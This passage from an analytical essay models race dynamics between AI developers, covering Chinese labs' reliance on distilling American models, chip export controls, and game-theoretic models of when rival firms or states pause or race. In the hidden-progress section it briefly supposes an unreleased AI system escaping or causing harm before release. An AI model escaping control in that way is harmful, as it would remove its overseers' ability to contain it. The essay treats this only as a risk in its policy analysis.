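The formula also treats breaches as independent events at a constant rate. Kaplow (2013), who studied compliance in the nuclear non-proliferation regime, describes why they may not be independent. If a state's willingness to comply depends on whether others comply, and it cannot be sure that they do, new information about their behaviour can change its own. One breach may therefore lead to others, as when the United States resumed nuclear testing two weeks after the Soviet Union in 1961. A long period without a known breach might reflect trust that discovering one breach could destroy.

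Nuclear weapons and advanced AI also offer different rewards for being first. A state that gets the bomb second still gains most of its value as a deterrent, so it has less need to be first. A great power's promise of protection can also substitute for a bomb, which fits Singh and Way's finding that states without such a promise were more likely to proliferate. No promise of protection would replace the profits a company expects from advanced AI, and if the first developer could dominate all the others, rivals would have more reason to hurry than most nuclear states had. But states can break agreements without the prospect of a large reward, as the Soviet Union did when it violated the Biological Weapons Convention for weapons whose delivery systems could not reach the continental United States.

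A nuclear weapon also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which require specialised facilities that inspectors can monitor. Governments can restrict AI chips as well, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen in a comparable way. Theft of AI is also harder to notice, because copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, whereas someone may notice that plutonium is missing. These differences suggest that once someone had built the AI, it would spread faster than nuclear weapons did, so the nuclear rate of one new state every nine years is probably too low to use for AI developers.

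## Would rivals keep going if the leader slowed down?

In the rule for when to cross, the rival's chance of crossing each year is fixed, whatever the leader does. That would suit a rival that works entirely on its own. But Chinese AI companies learn a great deal from American ones, so they might slow down if the American companies did.

The essay *America First* points out a tension in the usual case for racing. Some people who say that China would overtake the United States if American companies paused also say that Chinese models owe their progress to copying American ones. If the copying matters that much, slowing American models alone might slow AI everywhere, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation.

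### How followers draft

ChinaTalk calls this dependence *drafting*, a term from cycling. A cyclist who rides close behind another meets less wind and can keep pace with far less effort. In AI, drafting means advancing faster by following a leader, and it takes several forms.

The best documented way for a follower to copy a leader is distillation. A developer puts a huge number of questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now use more than half of their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower that copies what the model learned saves much of that computing power because it doesn't have to run the trials itself. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on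 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that accusation, and Moonshot denies that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

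Distillation has limits. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. The smallest scored 84% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but only 34% on a harder science test, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company match a leader with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

Followers can also copy methods that a leader has already proved. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several other companies produced their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less computing power. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one team succeeds, the others know it is possible and focus their effort on it. Even so, a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with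 it.

Waiting makes training materials cheaper as well. Leading companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely, and for much less, a few months later. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical case of two identical companies, one of which waits and buys the same materials for a tenth of the price. The company that waits gets the same results and can spend the savings on something else. Knowledge also leaks through stolen secrets, blog posts and gossip at parties.

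Followers soon pick up what one of them has learned. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, other Chinese developers can distil that copy.

### How far behind would China be alone?

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis estimates that China's measured lag behind the United States, about 6 to 7 months, would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow the US.

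The longer figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the institute expects the American companies' 16-fold advantage in computing power to give them a 13-month lead. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead. ChinaTalk's author suspects that drafting as a whole recovers slightly more, because distillation is only one part of it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

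These estimates are consistent, since 13 months minus 6.5 is roughly the lag that Epoch AI measured. But the evidence on distillation is thin, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and other estimates vary quite a lot. If Chinese companies were better at using scarce chips, some of those 6.5 months would come from their own work, and they would keep that gain if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts this, partly because Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

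The same figures give a rough way to convert computing power into time. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, a *k*-fold advantage is worth

*13 × ln k / ln 16*

months. Each doubling is then worth about three months, and a fourfold advantage is worth 6.5. That agrees with 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, which compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

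### Catching up and going first

A measured lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast. Neither figure covers how long a follower would take to build something that nobody has built.

If all American companies stopped developing new models today but kept selling their best ones, a Chinese company could go on copying those and might match them in about seven months. It would then have nothing left to copy. By ChinaTalk's figures, its own work alone would have taken 13 or 14 months to reach that point, so it might stall for half a year before moving ahead. If the dangerous step required another six months of progress, the company might need 19 or 20 months in total to reach it.

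| What the rival has to do | Estimate from the measured lag | Estimate without further drafting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match a model on sale | 7 months | Not applicable |
| Match a system the leader keeps private | 7 months | 13–14 months |
| Go six months beyond anybody's best system | 13 months | 19–20 months |

The times in the last column are probably too long, because they leave out any boost that copied skills give to a company's own discoveries. Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Still, a developer that expects a rival seven months behind to cross in seven months may be underestimating how long it has by half a year or more.

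Some Chinese executives see the same limit. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. Another report attributed the ban to ByteDance's wish to avoid angering the White House.

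A leader can also help its rivals just by showing what is worth attempting. *The Imitation Trap* reports an unnamed source's claim that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. This is only one anecdote, but it matters for Bostrom's suggestion of building a dangerous system first and pausing afterwards. Even if the leader kept the system private, rivals who heard that it worked would know where to put their effort. If the leader stopped earlier, they would have to work that out themselves.

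### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk applies its estimates to two kinds of American slowdown. One restricts what companies can use, for example by capping their computing power or stopping them from using AI to automate AI research. The author concludes that this would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power the previous one took.

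By the conversion above, halving the American companies' computing power would set them back about three months. Cutting it to a quarter would set them back 6.5 months, roughly the whole measured lead. Chinese companies might then draw level by drafting behind them, but they would still have less computing power than the Americans and would find it harder to pull ahead.

A lasting freeze would reduce the American lead much more than a single cut. Suppose computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent growth in new capacity. If Chinese companies' computing power kept growing at that pace while American companies' stood still, the American lead would shrink by about four months every year. The measured lead would disappear in a year and a half, and the full 16-fold advantage in three years. Drafting therefore offers some protection during a short slowdown but very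 little during a pause until 2040.

Epoch AI expects that companies with the most computing power will be able to run more AI systems to speed up their research, which could widen their lead over the next few years. A ban on automated research would also make American companies give up this advantage, while Chinese companies could still use whatever AI they had.

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, companies keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies delay their releases by another six, Chinese companies lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. Their own releases would probably come later too, so the public ranking might hardly change. The author thinks delays would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it, and that the US could combine delays with limits on computing power.

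However, as ChinaTalk points out, releasing systems later does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the leading companies. The delay helps if the danger comes from wide use of a system, but it does not postpone the dangerous step if building the system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Nobody knows what form a slowdown would take, and ChinaTalk says that every version involves trade-offs. American companies would lose income, although their customers would not necessarily switch to Chinese models. ChinaTalk still concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, so it could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China. Ordinary safety rules would affect the race even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1–2%.

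### Why a rival might carry on

Drafting behind the leader matters much less if only one American company stops, because its closest rivals can advance the frontier themselves. ChinaTalk's argument applies to a slowdown that includes those rivals too.

China also has reasons to continue. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times argues that China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States and can connect data centres with less political resistance. Agreeing to slow down now would limit China just as those advantages begin to matter. The piece also claims that Chinese models are closing the gap, but measurements from late 2026 make that doubtful.

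Chinese officials may not believe in the slowdown. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace together with tighter export controls, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports on a Chinese newspaper article, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "No company will actually slow down." He thinks each one wants the others to stop while it keeps going. These are comments for the press, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese companies would do if American ones visibly stopped.

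A Chinese government that took the race more seriously could also pool the country's AI chips, which are spread across many companies. The 16-fold figure compares only the top companies. In a forecast for 2026 and 2027, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* considers a Chinese national project with 10% of the world's AI computing power, against 15–20% for the leading American company. The American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power, which by the same conversion gives it a lead of two or three months. If a slowdown alarmed Beijing into starting such a project, it could remove most of the protection that drafting seems to offer.

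Even if followers slow down, they may slow down less than the leader does. The gap then shrinks, leaving the leader less time to spare later, when it may need that time most. This happens in ChinaTalk's scenario of limits on computing power.

Researchers and investors can also move to rivals. Researchers need chips for their experiments, and a Shanghai investor quoted in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* warns that talent may leave China to get computing power. Researchers could leave the United States for the same reason if American companies had to cut back. Epoch AI finds that the richest companies attract top researchers partly by paying more, so a slowdown that reduced their income could make it harder to keep staff. Investors would have fewer obvious alternatives, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI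 and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

Bostrom warns that work may shift to less scrupulous actors. Such a shift is more worrying than the leader simply losing its lead, because it affects how dangerous the next version would be. He adds that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. Developers could then make a sudden, riskier jump when the pause ends or, in an extreme case, run dangerous models on consumer hardware that nobody can police.

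### Holding rivals back

A government can also try to lower the rival rate directly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies have found ways round the rules. Mint's article cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented access to foreign data centres provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

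A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. VOA reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, was already late, and that one source thought the rule could delay it until 2027. If Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Companies that own many Nvidia chips, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, will be less affected.

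Losing the rented quarter would put Chinese companies a little over a month further behind, by the conversion used earlier. Losing the smuggled chips as well would put them almost three months further behind, bringing the total lag to roughly eight or nine months. Tom's Hardware's figure of up to nine months is therefore plausible, though it is unattributed and also includes the effect of curbs on distillation.

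CFR makes the bolder claim that closing every loophole in access to chips, models and chipmaking tools would open a lead of years. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Losing all of them would add about five months to the lead. Combined with the 13 or 14 months without drafting, that makes about a year and a half. So a lead of several years would require the gap in computing power to keep growing.

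Curbs on distillation may work faster, because companies use distilled data mainly to refine models between major releases. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These results are early, and each company was assessing its own defences. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures.

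Even a 99% cut in the text that rivals can collect from a leading model might leave them enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, a Chinese company, may have obtained 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, Anthropic's model, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Cutting 100 billion by 90–99% leaves between 1 and 10 billion, although matching today's best models would take far more than matching R1. Hiding a model's reasoning also gives less protection in programming, where customers can still see the code and the actions that produced it. Large Chinese companies with plenty of their own data depend less on distillation, according to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*.

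These curbs overlap with ChinaTalk's argument for delaying releases. If American companies have already stopped most distillation, holding a model back takes much less away from Chinese companies, so adding the two effects together would count the same six months twice.

Critics reply that such measures harden the rivalry. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry and to use computing power more efficiently. Building that industry will take time, as Huawei's next AI chip offers 2 petaflops (a measure of calculating speed) at low precision, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

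If those efforts succeed, the controls will have gained time but made the rival more independent. A company that depends on copying has to wait for the leader, but once controls have forced it to build its own methods, data and chips, it can go first, and an American slowdown would no longer slow it. Controls are therefore most useful to a developer that needs a year or two for safety work and has a plan for using that time.

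### What this does to the case for acting early

The rule should use the rate at which the rival would cross while the leader waits. A forecast based on years when the leader kept advancing will be too high if the rival was moving faster because it followed the leader.

How much this matters depends on how quickly safety improves. If the developer starts with a step risk of 25%, as before, and knows when the rival will be able to cross, it should act just before then.

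| Time until the rival can cross | Step risk at that point if it falls by 9.5% a year | Step risk if it halves every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 24% | 17% |
| 13.5 months | 22% | 11% |
| 19.5 months | 21% | 8% |

An extra six months removes about a third of the remaining risk if safety progress is fast, but hardly changes the risk if progress is slow. The case for acting early is therefore weakest when the rival depends on the leader and the leader has safety work it can finish quickly.

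The benefit is smaller when the rival might act at any moment. If safety work removes only 9.5% of the risk a year and the rival's version carries a 30% risk, the developer should act at once whether the rival takes an average of 7 months or 13.5. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait grows from under three months when the rival averages 7 months to almost seven when it averages 13.5.

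A rival can also speed up when the leader slows down. In the earlier example, halving the rival's rate lengthened the best wait from about two years to almost five. Raising the rate from 20% to 30% a year would shorten the best wait to about one year.

If a slowdown shifts work to a riskier developer, that can cancel the gain from a slower rival. Suppose the slowdown halves the rival rate to 10%, but the work moves to a developer whose version has a 45% step risk instead of 30%. The best wait is then less than a year, shorter than if the rival had never slowed down. The two effects cancel out at a step risk of about 40%. Anyone who argues that a slowdown would hold rivals back therefore also needs to say which developers would keep working.

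The case for hurrying towards the dangerous step and then pausing just before it is also weaker if followers learn from each model the leader releases, because faster releases speed them up too. The leader may then reach that point earlier, with much the same lead in months and less safety work done.

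## When do rivals hold back of their own accord?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes him alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who agreed but said an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. If both men meant it, each company's speed depends on what it expects the other to do.

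Game theory can derive the rival rate from both sides' choices rather than assume it. The method is to find an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. In some equilibria the rival goes as fast as it can, while in others it holds back for as long as the leader does, even without a treaty, because holding back leaves it better off.

### Stopping in full view

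*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop the same dangerous technology. Each firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Until both firms stop advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk at any moment depends only on how far the more advanced firm has got. A firm that stops cannot restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built.

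A firm whose rival stands still should stop when

*π′ / π ≤ λ*

where *π* is its profit, *π′* is the yearly rate at which its own progress raises that profit, and *λ* is the hazard of disaster. If progress adds 30% a year to profit and the hazard is 20% a year, the firm carries on. This resembles Binder's rule, but the hazard has the opposite effect. In Binder's model a high hazard is a reason to stop waiting, because the danger comes from waiting. Here the danger comes from advancing, so a high hazard is a reason to stop.

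Competition can keep firms from stopping for a long time. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if its units of time are years, the hazard of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by about half each year. If the firms always split the market evenly, progress adds 30% a year to each firm's profit, and both stop after about one year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If the more capable firm also wins a larger share of the market, progress is worth 80% a year to equally advanced firms. The more advanced firm then stops after between 1.9 and 3.5 years, with a 44% to 78% chance of disaster by that point.

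The firms do stop, though, because each can see at once when the other has stopped. Suppose both have reached the level at which a firm would no longer gain by advancing if its rival stood still. If one stops there, the other sees it and has no reason to go on. The firm that stops can foresee this, so it need not fear that its rival will race ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms never go past this level in equilibrium, and that the same reasoning works with more than two firms.

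### When news travels slowly

If a firm stops and its rival doesn't notice right away, the rival keeps improving its technology, so the firm falls behind and the danger continues. If the rival takes long enough to notice, stopping alone is worse than racing forever. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes, even though both would prefer to stop together.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how slow the news has to be. Let *α* be the yearly rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *ρ* the rate at which the firm discounts future profit. With a constant hazard *λ* that is greater than *α*, endless racing is an equilibrium if the average time to detect a stop is longer than

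*(λ − α + β) / (ρα)*

In the paper's example, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25, *ρ* is 0.1 and the hazard, *λ*, is 1, which gives a limit of 15 years. The firms can tolerate such a long delay only because racing is so dangerous. Stopping together would be worth ten times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing forever only 1.2 times. If the hazard were 0.6, the limit would be seven years. If the hazard stayed at 1 but the firms discounted the future three times as heavily, the limit would be five years.

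When detection is slow, the two firms may race forever, but there are also equilibria in which both stop. Faster detection doesn't make them stop immediately, because each would rather stop second. Both may therefore continue for a while past the point where they should have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that this delay becomes very short when detection is fast.

### Doubts about the rival

So far, each firm knows that the other is sensible. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. Even a rational rival would carry on if it sincerely thought the hazard was tiny, like the most optimistic developer in the unilateralist's curse.

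The result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is sensible. With the figures above and an average detection time of two years, there are three zones:

| Chance that the rival is sensible | What two sensible firms do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Can stop at once, and become less likely to race forever as trust rises |

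In the top zone, the chance that two sensible firms race forever has an upper limit that falls quickly as they trust each other more. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is sensible, the limit is about 4%.

The firms need so little trust in each other because the danger is so great. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, sensible firms would always race unless each thought the other at least 38% likely to be sensible. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, provided both firms recognise it.

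Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make firms less likely to stop, and then more likely. Suppose two firms agree to stop on the same day. Each might be tempted to keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. If confirmation takes years, waiting for it is dangerous, and a firm may prefer to keep the agreement. If confirmation takes only months, waiting carries little risk, so both wait and neither stops. If detection is faster still, a firm can risk stopping alone, because a sensible rival will soon follow.

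With trust at about 8%, for example, the firms can stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. If it takes less than seven months, they can stop together again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement between firms that hardly trust each other. Firms that are sure of each other's good sense don't have this problem.

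### Pacing instead of stopping

A permanent stop is an extreme choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can choose any speed between zero and a maximum, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the maximum speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety research can handle. *Racing* means going at full speed, and *pacing* means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

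To compare the two, start with both firms level and exactly at the safety limit. If both race, each firm's profit grows by *α − β* a year, because its own progress adds *α* and its rival's takes away *β*. If both pace, profit grows by only *g(α − β)*, but there is no hazard. With discount rate *ρ* and hazard *λ*, the two policies are worth the following multiples of current yearly profit:

*racing: 1 / (ρ + λ − (α − β))*

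*pacing: 1 / (ρ − g(α − β))*

Pacing is worth at least as much when

*λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)*

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by pacing. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed (*g* = 0.5) and *α − β* is 0.1, racing adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing pays at least as well as racing when the hazard is 5% a year or more. In the full model, the hazard can rise as the firms get further ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an *effective hazard*, the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same as under the changing hazard.

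The 5% figure determines when both firms would be better off pacing. Whether they do pace depends on a second number, (1 − *g*)*α*, because a leader that slows down alone reduces its own growth but not its rival's. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, a leader that slows alone loses 15 points of growth a year, three times as much as if both firms slowed.

| Effective hazard | What can be stable |
| --- | --- |
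| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| 5% to 15% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing |

These cutoffs apply when each firm's strategy depends only on the current position. In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. With a hazard of 10% and a discount rate of 15%, each firm gets 50% more value if both pace than if both race, yet a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down against such a rival reduces the value of the leader's business by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep the leader racing.

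Firms that would all gain from pacing may therefore still fail to do it. The same was true in the experimental race described earlier. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that if each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole race, everyone playing Safe and everyone playing Unsafe would both be stable outcomes when the maximum risk of a setback was between about 52% and 92%. The 60% and 90% groups fall within that range, and players in both chose Unsafe more than half the time.

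When safety research is faster, firms give up less by pacing themselves. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. This is more encouraging than the result of the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a safer technology could tempt both sides to use it recklessly. The results differ because better safety research here lets firms advance faster without taking any risk.

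Pacing becomes much harder once the firms have moved far beyond what safety research can handle. Existing systems remain dangerous in this model, so a pause does not remove the danger until safety research catches up. If catching up would take too long, the leader keeps racing, even if it would have paced from a safer starting point.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar effect when they change the model in *Racing to Ruin* so that the danger remains after both firms stop. A firm then stops only when its profit growth is at most *λ′ / (ρ + λ)*, where *λ′* is how fast the hazard is rising. Suppose the discount rate *ρ* is 10% and each further year of progress adds 1 point to the yearly hazard *λ*. If the hazard is already 5%, a firm stops when its profit growth falls to 6.7%. If the hazard is already 40%, it carries on until growth falls to 2%, because it has so little future left to protect.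 A rival that thinks the world is already very dangerous may therefore be harder to restrain.

### Hidden progress

AI companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so a rival may not see a broken promise until long after it happens. Fudenberg and Koh represent this in their model as a fixed delay between building a system and releasing it. With the delay, a firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead while its rival is still holding back. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can no longer catch up.

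Pacing can last only if the delay stays within a limit that depends on the level of hazard. The table applies the paper's formula to the example above, with a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard.

| Hazard once firms pass the safety limit | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
| --- | --- |
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | Almost 6 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

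Hidden progress matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. In that case, a release delay of a few months could be enough to make pacing unsustainable, but at a hazard of 10% the same delay would make no difference. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay in the table, so a short delay makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside organisation, such as the evaluation group METR, monitor and report on their internal research. Their calculation also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and poses no danger. If a system could escape or cause harm before its release, a secret race would be more dangerous than their model implies, and rivals would learn of the system only after the risk had begun.

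### When a greater danger does not deter

In both of these models, firms are more careful when the danger is greater. As noted earlier, the race to deploy AGI in Tan's model has the opposite result. Each player can pay a cost *I* to deploy first and win a prize *V*. With probability *p*, the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The player that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize if all goes well. The two payoffs are

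*first: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I*

*second: S(1 − p)V − pD*

The expected loss, *pD*, is the same in both and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever

*V > I / ((1 − p)(1 − 2S))*

Suppose deployment costs 10, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and second place is worth nothing. The table shows how large the prize must be before deployment makes sense from each point of view.

| Loss to each player | To beat the rival | To make an expected profit | To benefit both players together |
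| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

If a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 and the prize is between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling this loss raises the top of the range to 62.5 without making either player more cautious.

The key assumption is that if one player waits, the other deploys. Tan states this explicitly, treating a rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. Waiting then does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. By contrast, Tan notes that in a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does make it more cautious.

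A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let *c* be the chance that the rival also holds back if the player waits, leaving both with nothing gained or lost. With second place still worth nothing, the player deploys only if

*V > (I + cpD) / (1 − p)*

When *c* is zero, the result is the same as Tan's. When *c* is 50%, a catastrophic loss of 100 raises the required prize from 12.5 to 25, and a loss of 200 raises it to 37.5. The danger deters a player only to the extent that the player's own restraint might prevent the catastrophe.

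The threshold in the table also depends on the assumption that second place is worthless. If the runner-up received a quarter of the prize, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25, even against a rival that was sure to deploy. With a 40% share and a loss of 100, it would rise to 62.5, the level best for both players together. With an equal split, neither player would gain by going before the other. Tan therefore suggests agreements to share the gains from AGI, along with a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed a system without independent safety certification.

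Tan also considers a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If its risk is 20% and it thinks its rival's is 25%, it expects deploying first to avoid 5 percentage points of risk. When the loss is 100, this excess risk, introduced earlier, adds 5 to the value of going first, and the required prize falls from 12.5 to about 6. When the loss is 200, the required prize falls to zero. The players most worried about catastrophe may therefore hurry the most. If each player thinks its own system is safer, both will hurry, although at least one is wrong.

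According to Tan, a limited AI disaster would not slow the race just by raising both players' estimate of *D*; it would also have to lead to new rules or change how much the winner gains. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that the rival will keep racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms would stop earlier if an accident convinced them that the hazard was higher.

In Tan's account, monitoring has another drawback. A leader can relax if it has proof that its rival is years away, but a trailing developer that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, monitoring helps by showing one firm that the other has slowed down. The effect of monitoring could therefore depend on whether it reveals who is ahead or who is keeping a promise.

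### Could states choose a moratorium?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead two states to halt work on superintelligence. In their model, each state either races or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses can still win, and its system is then completely safe.

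A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and *1 − W* to the loser, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control lowers each state's payoff by *C*. A third number, *σ*, measures how unpredictable the winner is. When *σ* is low, the more capable state nearly always wins, and cutting corners brings a large advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

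The table applies those formulas to two equally capable states.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, racing and pausing are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. In the top row, for instance, a mutual pause becomes possible when losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and becomes the only stable outcome at about nine times.

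In that row, second place is worth nothing, as in Tan's model, yet a large enough danger still deters both states from racing. A state that pauses while its equally capable rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, which would prevent the catastrophe, so the danger no longer cancels out when the state compares pausing with racing.

A lead affects the two sides' incentives differently. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, that state pauses regardless of what its rival does once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those values, only the leader pauses. Weaker teams also took more risk in the earlier model of cutting corners.

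The thresholds look low to anyone who thinks that losing control could mean extinction. They also depend on the assumed 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If a government expected the same advantage from racing but thought the risk was only 2%, a mutual pause in the top row would be possible only if *C* exceeded about 18, and certain only if it exceeded about 84. Governments that disagree only about the risk could therefore reach opposite decisions.

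Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not how governments weigh the danger against the advantage of winning, which they may also have come to see as greater. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The game in its model is also played only once, so neither state can respond when the other breaks its word.

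### What raises or lowers the rival rate

These models suggest that a careful developer estimating the rival rate should consider, among other things, how long a rival would take to notice that the leader had slowed down, and how long the leader would take to notice cheating. Historically, detection times have ranged from immediate for nuclear tests to more than fourteen years for the Soviet biological weapons programme. For AI companies, the delay is probably months if outsiders can judge only released models, and shorter if they can inspect internal work.

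The value of coming second is harder to judge. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so being slightly behind is not ruinous today. Rivals will have more reason to hurry if they come to believe that the first superintelligence would let its owner shut everyone else out. A credible promise to share the gains would give them less reason to hurry, but it would have to be enforceable against a winner that might by then be too powerful to sue.

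A rival's good sense is the hardest of these conditions to observe. A chief executive gives up nothing by saying he would stop if everyone else did. Letting in outside inspectors is better evidence, because a company that planned to race in secret would risk being caught. The rival's own estimate of the risk also matters, since a sensible rival that sees little danger will still race.

Even moderate trust can greatly change how long a developer should wait. In the main example, the rival crosses at a rate of 20% a year with a step risk of 30%. If there is a 50% chance that the rival will never cross while the developer waits, and the developer cannot tell in advance, the rival rate is 10% a year at first. Each year without a crossing makes it more likely that the rival is holding back, so after five such years the rate falls to about 5%.

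| Chance that the rival holds back | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2 years | 76% |
| 20% | Almost 4 years | 77% |
| 50% | 31 years | 83% |

The best plan changes abruptly when the chance that the rival will hold back is about one in three. Below that, the developer should act within a few years. Above it, the developer should wait for decades, because a rival that has not acted in the first ten years or so probably never will. If a developer put the chance at 50% but still acted after two years, as if the rival were sure to race, its chance of a good outcome would be 78% instead of 83%. Trusting a rival that was in fact racing would reduce the chance of a good outcome by about as much, from 76% to 70%.

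## Why does this risk usually outweigh the other hazards of waiting?

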